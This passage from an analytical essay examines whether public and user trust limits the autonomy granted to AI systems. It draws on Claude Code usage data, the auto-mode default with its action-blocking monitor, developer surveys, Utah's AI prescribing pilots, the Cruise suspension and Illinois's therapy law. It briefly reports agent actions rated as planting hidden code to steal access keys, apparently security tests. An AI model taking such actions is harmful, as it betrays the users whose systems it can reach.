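Users who reached 750 sessions between 19 September and the report's publication on 18 February averaged about five sessions a day. These unusually heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically, 80% never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of those who do. Automatic approval saves time, so people who like it may well use the product more.

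Experience could also change behaviour without changing trust. New users may not know they can turn the prompts off. Over time they may also learn to keep backups and run the agent on a copy of their files. In the general claim, A ≤ g(T, S), these precautions lower the stakes (S) and leave trust (T) unchanged.

Better models could also lead users to monitor less, because they can take on longer jobs. If each approval takes ten seconds, supervising a job with 20 steps takes about three minutes, but supervising one with 200 steps takes about 33. A programmer might approve the steps of the longer job automatically even if she expects the same rate of mistakes per step. If trust is defined as reduced monitoring, this would wrongly count as more trust.

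Among businesses that build their own agents on its models, Anthropic found that humans were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is the opposite of the relationship in Mohsin and colleagues' formula, where autonomy falls as complexity rises. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. The company used its model Claude to judge both complexity and human involvement, and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

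Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the top one in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. But the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. The measure can therefore change because different people are using the product. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people, on the same model and similar tasks, and periodically asking how much they trust it.

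### Risky actions and autonomous ones

The same report includes a rough test of whether autonomy declines as the stakes rise. Claude rated 998,481 actions by business customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and Anthropic grouped similar actions together. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both.

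This fits the general claim, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because risky actions were rare at any level of autonomy. If 5% of actions were risky, 20% were highly autonomous and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be both. Some risky actions were highly autonomous. Those that planted hidden code to steal access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic believes many of these were security tests.

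### A new default

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" unless users chose otherwise. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. These checks replace the approval prompts, although the agent may still ask the user after a block. Large companies had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

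When Anthropic changed the default, permitted autonomy rose immediately for everyone who had left the settings alone, even if their trust had not changed. Users kept some control because they could switch back. But staying with a default is weak evidence of trust, because some people never look at the settings. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, since it found that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

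The prompts may have restrained the agent less than they appeared to. Users approved 97% of them, which Anthropic suggests was often a reflex, though it could also mean that most commands were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did scrutinise some decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts bypassed. Before August, the default setting understated how much autonomy users permitted.

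### More agents, mostly supervised

Surveys of programmers cover many more products and companies, but they depend on what people report. The table combines several of them.

| What respondents reported | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusting the accuracy of AI | 31% (2024) | 46% (2025) |
| Using AI agents at work | 31% (2025) | 59% (April 2026) |
| Letting agents write data, among teams that use agents | 52% (2025) | 89% (2026) |
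| Allowing some changes to live systems without human review, or planning to within a year, among organisations with autonomous agents | 75% (July 2026) | 56% (August 2026) |

The first row comes from the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as reported by Tech Brew (2025). As distrust rose, the share of developers who used AI or planned to also rose, from 76% to 84%.

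In a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that the use of agents had risen. Still, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

The third row is from *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026), for which the investment firm and two software companies surveyed more than 1,000 engineers. An agent with write access can change a customer's record as well as read it. Notion (2026), one of the two software companies, reports that 10% of those using agents let them only read, 65% let them write with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy. Much of the increase in write access could therefore be in supervised work, which needs less trust.

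The last row shows a change in the opposite direction, a fall of 19 percentage points in a month. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports it from surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat. The survey question combines what organisations allow now with what they plan to allow, so postponed plans could account for the entire fall. A fall this large and fast could also mean that different organisations answered.

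In the first three rows, autonomy grew while trust was low, or at least after it had fallen. The rows come from different samples, though, so the people who distrusted AI may not be the ones who gave agents more access. The rows also don't rule out an upper limit on autonomy. Developers who doubt an agent's accuracy can let it do more work as long as they check the results.

The latest trust figures seem to reverse the trend. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts the share of respondents with some trust in AI's output at 87%, compared with 31% a year before. But the answer options had changed, and the new ones were mostly conditional:

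| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Psychologists take trust to involve being vulnerable to a mistake, so trusting an output only after checking it is barely trust in their sense. Only the 6.6% expressed the kind of trust that would support letting AI make important decisions alone. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

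Developers who use AI more trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. As with Claude Code, this may be because using AI builds trust or because people who distrust it use it less.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* finds that Britons worry about AI, especially about privacy and trust, yet half use it every week. This resembles the "trust paradox" in Kreps and colleagues' experiments, but asking a chatbot for a recipe gives it almost no autonomy. Government decisions are a harder test because they allow systems to act on people who have not chosen to use them.

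### Utah gives permission to gather evidence

In its agreements on AI prescribing, Utah first grants a small amount of permission and then uses it to learn whether to permit more, which reverses the order that the general claim suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its programme as "Regulatory Mitigation, Not Endorsement", with 12-month tests that provide data before the state makes policy. It says it aims to observe and learn, protect the public and foster innovation.

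In the Doctronic case, therefore, a law inviting companies to apply came first, followed by a company's proposal. The safety evidence available at the start came from the applicant. When Utah announced the agreement in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Having physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients made the accuracy of this claim less important.

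Most of Utah's medical licensing board objected to the state's programme, with little visible effect on what the state permitted. The board sent its letter on 20 April, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts, and the Utah Department of Commerce dated its reply the next day. Six months later the state allowed Nolla Health's system to write first prescriptions for acne. But the physicians who review the prescriptions do affect what the state permits, because their findings decide whether a system moves to the next phase.

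Nolla Health's system chooses new drugs, which requires more judgement than renewing old ones as Doctronic's does, yet it needs a physician's prior approval for only the first 100 patients, compared with 250 for Doctronic's. Officials may have trusted AI prescribing more (a higher T) after ten months of experience with Doctronic, or they may have seen less danger (a lower S), since an acne cream can do less harm than a blood thinner. The numbers fit both explanations.

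Public trust could still have mattered if officials avoided riskier proposals for fear of an outcry, but neither pilot's phases depend on public opinion.

### San Francisco and the end of Cruise

California's dispute over driverless taxis began when the state let companies expand service despite local objections. The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a company could run cars without a driver, and the state Public Utilities Commission decided whether it could charge passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had opposed this, partly because driverless cars had got in the way of fire engines. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

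On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

The DMV's two main reasons were that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, though Cruise said at the time that it had shown them the whole video. These reasons closely match the two parts of trust in the recreancy theorem, competence and fiduciary responsibility. Because the DMV cited both, the case can't show whether the agency would have suspended an equally unsafe company that had been open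 about the crash.

In Cruise's case, the incident clearly came before the loss of trust, and the trust that mattered was a regulator's trust in one company. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 the Public Utilities Commission let it expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula.

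California's regulators withdrew permission from Cruise but not from Waymo, which suggests that distrust of driverless cars in general did not set the limit. Longoni and colleagues found that people who see one algorithm fail become suspicious of others, but the regulators had crash reports, videos and dealings with each company, which most of the public did not. A scandal may therefore damage an industry's reputation more than its permission to operate, provided that the regulator can tell the companies apart.

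Waymo is also a difficult case for the idea that trust sets an upper limit on autonomy. It has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, beginning in Phoenix, and an error by one of its cars could kill someone. Yet YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a poll of 1,164 American adults that September, found only 7% very enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars and 18% somewhat enthusiastic. If a highly autonomous system with lives at stake has been permitted for years with little public support, that would count against a limit. A defender of the idea could reply that enthusiasm is not trust, or that people in Phoenix and San Francisco trust the cars more than Americans as a whole do.

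### Driverless taxis for wary Britons

Britain has allowed driverless cars in law, but its public was the most wary of them in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, in October 2025, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any conditions. If cost and convenience were equal, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one.

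Parliament had already passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. It calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a much lower bar than the four- to fivefold margin in the Chinese survey. By February 2026, Waymo planned to carry passengers in London as soon as September, according to *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (Visavadia, 2026). In this case, permission came before the public was comfortable and relied on a promise of future safety evidence.

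Low average trust may not stop a driverless taxi service, because the service doesn't need most people as customers. If London's roughly seven million adults shared the national preferences, about 420,000 would prefer a driverless taxi. That could be plenty for a company with a few hundred cars. The 85% who prefer a human driver can keep using one, but as pedestrians and cyclists they can't avoid the driverless cars. Their distrust would limit autonomy only if it influenced Parliament or the regulator.

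It is also unclear how much of the public's unease about self-driving cars is about safety. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* finds that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Britons fear job losses most, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). A better safety record would not reassure a taxi driver who expects to lose her work, and might worry her more. A model that measures trust by discomfort would misrepresent this kind of opposition.

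National averages also hide much disagreement. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys conducted in 29 countries in 2024 and found that 57% of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to choose between conflicting views within its own population.

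### Illinois reserves therapy for humans

Some laws limit AI autonomy no matter how much the public trusts the system. Medical licensing laws already do this, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* names the practice of medicine by a machine as a chief legal concern about Doctronic's pilot. Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or communicating with clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing and similar work. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

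On the five-level scale for AI agents, the Act limits treatment planning to level 4, where a human approves, and bars AI from conversations with clients. Unlike Utah's phases, it has no provision for loosening these rules as evidence accumulates. Even a developer whose system outperformed therapists in every trial would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. Mohsin and colleagues' formula lacks this kind of cap.

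The law matches public opinion, as far as anyone has measured it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people trusted AI less with mental health than with travel and wanted it to do less there. But the survey came after the law, and there were several other pressures to pass it. Chatbots had reportedly given dangerous advice to people in distress. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members have both expertise in therapy and an interest in keeping the work, supported the bill. When the public, the experts and a profession with jobs at stake all want the same restriction, we can't tell from its passage which of them mattered.

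In the same year, Utah passed a law that lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data. Public trust alone could explain the difference only if people in the two states felt very differently about AI therapy. That is possible, but Bautista and colleagues found only modest differences in attitudes even between countries. Utah's AI office and its stated aim of fostering innovation are a more likely explanation.

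The Illinois law restricts what companies can sell more than what people can do. Someone can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about their depression. This is an exception to the rule that a system gets only as much autonomy as the least permissive of user, organisation and state will grant. A strict limit on licensed services could move some people towards products with less oversight.

### Decisions that leave no record

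These cases can't show how often trust limits autonomy, because they are well known for something unusual: a first permission, a serious crash or a new kind of ban. If distrust usually works by discouraging companies from applying, or by leading officials to turn them down quietly, its strongest effects would mostly go unrecorded. Ten proposals that companies dropped for fear of public anger would be better evidence for an upper limit than any of the cases in Utah or California, but those proposals would go unreported.

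The order of events does not establish a cause either. The DMV's reasons for suspending Cruise clearly connect the suspension to the earlier crash, but most decisions come with less explanation. Officials rarely cite an opinion poll even when they have read one, and a company that has lobbied for a rule may describe it as a response to public concern.

A fairer sample would be drawn from applications instead of news coverage. Utah's AI office could publish every proposal it receives, including those it refuses and those companies withdraw, with the autonomy requested, the autonomy granted and the reasons. If researchers also surveyed residents about each proposal before the decision, they could check whether the office grants less autonomy to systems the public distrusts when the risks and safety evidence are similar.
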